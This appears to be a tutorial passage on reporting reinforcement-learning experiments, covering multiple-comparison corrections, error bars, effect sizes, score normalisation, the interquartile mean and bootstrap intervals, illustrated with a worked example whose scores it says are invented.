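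A study may use a different test for each of the two outcomes, because Holm's method needs only a valid p-value from each. For example, it might use Welch's ANOVA to compare mean reward over the whole of training, and an exact test for counts to compare how many runs of each algorithm end above a success threshold. The reason for using different tests should come from the outcomes themselves or from earlier studies.

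### A model report

A report of the worked example could start by listing every score. The scores are invented, as are the details of the seeds and the plan below.

| Outcome | Algorithm | Runs | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | A | 6 | 57, 59, 60, 60, 61, 63 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Overall | B | 6 | 52, 54, 55, 55, 56, 58 | 55 | 2.0 |
| Overall | C | 6 | 46, 49, 50, 50, 51, 54 | 50 | 2.6 |
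| Late | A | 6 | 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82 | 80 | 1.4 |
| Late | B | 6 | 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87 | 85 | 1.4 |
| Late | C | 6 | 70, 80, 88, 92, 100, 110 | 90 | 14.2 |

| Outcome | Pair | Difference in means | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | A minus B | 5 | 1.3 to 8.7 |
| Overall | A minus C | 10 | 5.7 to 14.3 |
| Overall | B minus C | 5 | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| Late | B minus A | 5 | 2.4 to 7.6 |
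| Late | C minus A | 10 | −12.7 to 32.7 |
| Late | C minus B | 5 | −17.7 to 27.7 |

> Over the whole of training, A scored higher than B, and B scored higher than C. Late in training, B scored higher than A. C had the highest late mean, but its runs finished anywhere between 70 and 110, and six runs are too few to rank it against A or B. All 18 runs finished, and each used a different training seed from one random draw made before training began. Late-training performance is the mean of the last 5 of 100 evaluations. The six intervals come from the Games–Howell procedure at the 0.025 level for each outcome, and their joint confidence is about 95 per cent. Levene's test, using distances from the median, gave p = 0.91 for the overall scores and p = 0.0036 for the late scores (0.91 and 0.007 after Holm's correction). The analysis plan, dated before the first run, fixed both outcomes, the late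 window and every test.

The data support a reversal between A and B. Both intervals exclude zero, in opposite directions, which indicates that A earns more reward while learning and B performs better at the end. A reversal between A and C is only a possibility, because the late interval includes differences in both directions. Averaging each algorithm's rank over the two outcomes would hide these differences. A ranks first and third, B ranks second twice, and C ranks third and first, so all three would tie.

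Six scores per algorithm also fit in a plot, with one dot for each run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) urges researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can analyse them later. A data file should have one row per run, with its seed and both scores. The table sorts each list of scores separately, so it does not show whether C's worst run late in training was also its slowest to learn.

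### Choices that readers cannot see

A list of seeds lets readers check that the researcher did not select favourable ones, but it may not let them reproduce the runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds per Atari game, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated because arithmetic on graphics processors can vary between runs. A report should therefore name the hardware and the software versions too. It should also state whether the algorithms shared seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports this by defining each difference between two variants as the mean of 50 differences between runs with the same seed number.

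Readers also need to know how many runs started, how many failed and how the researcher handled the failed runs. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly, because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping a bad run. Limits on episode length can also hide failures, in a less obvious way. When Patterson and colleagues trained an agent on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the short limits cut off the worst results, which raised the mean and made the runs look more alike.

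Papers average results over different late windows of training, so a report needs to state which window it uses. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over the last 10 per cent of training and *R2R2* (2026) over the last 20 per cent, while *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses 15 per cent for some experiments and 20 per cent for others. Showing how a different window would change the results also helps. In *Temporal-Causal Inference*, scoring each run by only its final checkpoint left the main method's position unchanged but spread the scores of the neural-network variants more widely.

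A report should state which centre Levene's test used and whether a t-test was Welch's, pooled or paired, because the name of a test is rarely enough. It should also include any decisions made after seeing the data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that its main results originally used three seeds and presents further results with nine, so readers can take the change into account.

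Tuning can matter more than any of these choices. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. In 92 per cent of 731 combinations of algorithm and data set, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings (such as the learning rate) than between seeds. IQL overtook BCQ once both were thoroughly tuned. A report should give the number of settings tried for each algorithm, and the final runs should use new seeds, because the winning setting may have scored best partly by luck on the old ones.

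### Three kinds of error bar

An error bar can show the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval. The table gives all three for C's late mean of 90, for six runs and for 24 runs with the same spread.

| Error bar | Half-length | 6 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $s$ | 75.8 to 104.2 | 75.8 to 104.2 |
| Standard error | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | 84.2 to 95.8 | 87.1 to 92.9 |
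| 95% confidence interval | $t_{n-1,\,0.975}\; s/\sqrt{n}$ | 75.1 to 104.9 | 84.0 to 96.0 |

The standard deviation describes how much runs differ, so it is the relevant error bar for someone who will train one model. The confidence interval describes how precisely the runs estimate the mean. With six runs, the two bars are almost the same length, so readers need a label to distinguish them.

The standard error makes the shortest bar and is the hardest to interpret. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* explains that the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68 per cent confidence interval in large samples, but only a 64 per cent interval with six observations and a 58 per cent interval with three. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, finds that clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation and basic science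 papers the standard error, so readers from different fields may expect the bars on the same plot to show different quantities. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph did not specify its type of error bar. It also cites evidence that published researchers confuse the types of error bar.

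Even correctly labelled confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two algorithms by eye, because they can overlap when the difference is significant. The 95 per cent intervals for the overall means of A and B each extend about 2.1 points either side, so they would separate only if the means differed by more than 4.2 points. Welch's t-test for that one pair would be significant from a difference of 2.6 points. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the difference between two algorithms with its own interval.

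### Effect sizes

The difference in points, with its interval, should come first. Readers can weigh it against the effort of switching algorithms, and it does not depend on what else was in the study.

Standardised effect sizes are less stable because they depend on which standard deviation is used. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, usually a pooled one. The late scores of B and C differ by 5 points. Dividing this difference by the pooled standard deviation of 10.1 gives a $d$ of 0.50, while dividing it by B's own standard deviation gives 3.5 and dividing it by C's gives 0.35.

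The pooled version also depends on how many runs each algorithm had. If B had 60 runs and C still had six, and the means and variances stayed the same, the pooled standard deviation would fall to 4.2 and $d$ would rise to 1.2. A researcher who needs a standardised figure, for example to combine studies, should say which standard deviation it uses. With six runs per group and equal variances, $d$ is also about 8 per cent too large on average.

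Eta squared is the share of the total variation that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{sum of squares between groups}}{\text{total sum of squares}} .$$

Eta squared is 300/374 = 0.80 for the overall scores and 300/1,328 = 0.23 for the late scores. It tends to be too high in small samples because group means differ by chance even when the true means are equal. If the true means are equal and the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, its average for $k$ groups and $N$ total scores is $(k-1)/(N-1)$ instead of zero. This average is 0.12 with three groups of six runs and 0.25 with three groups of three.

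The related measure omega squared subtracts the contribution expected by chance. It is 0.77 for the overall scores and 0.12 for the late ones. Neither measure describes the difference between two particular algorithms, and both depend on which algorithms are in the study. Leaving C out of the late comparison would raise eta squared from 0.23 to 0.79, because most of the variation within groups comes from C.

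### Putting several tasks on one scale

A study with several tasks also has the problem of combining their scores. Returns on HalfCheetah run to thousands of points, while the return in Patterson and colleagues' maze cannot exceed 1, so an average of the two raw scores would depend almost entirely on HalfCheetah.

Researchers usually rescale each score between two reference points:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random policy's score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{random policy's score}} .$$

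On Atari games the reference is a human player, so a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. Easy games can still dominate the average. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined scored more than 50 times human level on the game James Bond.

Dividing by another algorithm's score is riskier. Suppose X scores 10 and 20 on two tasks, and Y scores 20 and 10. Dividing Y's scores by X's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25 per cent better, but dividing X's scores by Y's makes X look 25 per cent better. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this a critical flaw, since the choice of denominator can change the ranking. *R2R2* still measures each gain as a fraction of the baseline's average score, so a 2-point gain counts for a hundred times as much when the baseline scores 1 as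 when it scores 100.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean (IQM) as a summary that extreme scores cannot dominate. To compute it, the researcher pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The confidence interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task.

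Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs and compared algorithms by the median of their average scores on each game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. Medians from small sets varied so much that a dependable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs per game. The medians were also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

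Some published rankings proved unreliable. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat another, DER, but CURL's published result was the best of ten evaluations during training. When DER was scored the same way, it far exceeded that result. SPR's improvement over DER in median score was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

The IQM is still in use. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports it for the same 26 games, with five seeds each. The paper's new method, MeanQ-BBF, had an IQM 34 per cent higher than a scaled-up competitor's, but outperformed it on only 19 of the 26 games. Any such average should therefore come with a table of results for each task.

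When tasks have different numbers of runs, pooling all runs equally gives more weight to the tasks with more runs. *FERPO* (2026) corrects this by weighting each run by $1/(T n_t)$ before trimming, where $T$ is the number of tasks and $n_t$ is the number of runs on that task. In one suite, all 22 tasks counted equally even though they had between 7 and 20 runs each.

### What trimming leaves out

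Dropping the lowest quarter of scores can remove important failures. The hypothetical Algorithm D, which scored 90 in five runs and 0 in the sixth, has a mean of 75 but an IQM of 90. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of one standard algorithm on nearly every task they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They consider the IQM most useful across collections of tasks, where it removes games that are trivial or nearly impossible, and warn against using it on a single task just to get by with fewer runs.

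*Repairing Reward Functions* uses trimming in this doubtful way, discarding the two best and two worst of nine seeds in each environment. The paper's reason is that returns are heavy-tailed or fall into separate clusters, but then the discarded runs may be part of the method's real behavior.

The choice of summary measure can also change a ranking over several tasks. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, one variant came second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it failed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM excluded those seeds. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer the IQM, since it reports typical performance. But the failures matter to a developer who can do only one training run, which is a reason to report them alongside the IQM.

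### Which tasks, and how many

The stratified bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval shows how the results might vary with new seeds on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks, the intervals became much wider.

Running more seeds would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues measured this uncertainty by drawing 2,000 random subsets of their 57 continuous-control data sets at each of several sizes. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures in 25 per cent of the subsets with 10 data sets and 15 per cent of those with 20. By searching through the subsets, they could also find, for each of three algorithms, a benchmark of ordinary size on which it came first.

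*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) extends the bootstrap to agents that operate software. It resamples the scenarios within each application, then the configurations of each scenario, then the repeated attempts. Resampling only the attempts would understate the uncertainty, because attempts at one scenario share its difficulty.

### The alternative from Jordan and colleagues

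Jordan and colleagues asked in 2020 which algorithms work well with little or no tuning. Their method requires each algorithm to set its own hyperparameters, drawing them at random for every run if necessary, so algorithms that are hard to tune score poorly.

They put tasks on one scale by replacing each score with a performance percentile, the share of a reference algorithm's runs that score no higher. C's late scores have an average percentile of 0.67 when B is the reference. Apart from the handling of ties, this average is the same share of wins that the Mann–Whitney test uses.

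The weights of the tasks and reference algorithms come from a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to maximise the percentile, and the other picks a task and a reference algorithm to minimise it. The equilibrium puts more weight on combinations where the strongest algorithms do badly, so an algorithm cannot lead just because the benchmark has many tasks that suit it.

This approach requires many runs. Jordan and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs for each combination. Using their most cautious intervals, they could separate the top two algorithms from the other nine but could not rank the top two. They recommended between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per combination, which is feasible only when a run takes seconds.

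Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) revised this work in *Position*. They returned to averaging scores measured relative to other algorithms, and kept the mean instead of the IQM so that bad runs would count. To test bootstrap intervals, they treated about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms on each of 14 tasks as the ground truth, then drew small samples from them. When tasks were weighted equally, the intervals were reliable only with more than 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. With game-based weights, the intervals were reliable with fewer runs but too wide to separate most algorithms.

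Agarwal and colleagues had found about ten runs per task sufficient for good intervals. This conflicts less with the 2024 study's result than it seems to, because they checked one algorithm's interval at a time, while the 2024 study required the intervals for all eight algorithms to hold simultaneously. Its correction divided the error rate by 112, the number of combinations, which pushes the ends of each interval into the extreme tails of the bootstrap distribution, where estimates from a few runs are poor. A researcher who wants to rank many algorithms at once will probably need far more runs than one who wants an interval for a single average.

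Jordan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that benchmark scores should not be the only evidence for an algorithm. They recommend controlled experiments on how the algorithm works, which can often answer a narrower question with less computation. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers at a major 2022 conference, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and 51 contained such experiments.
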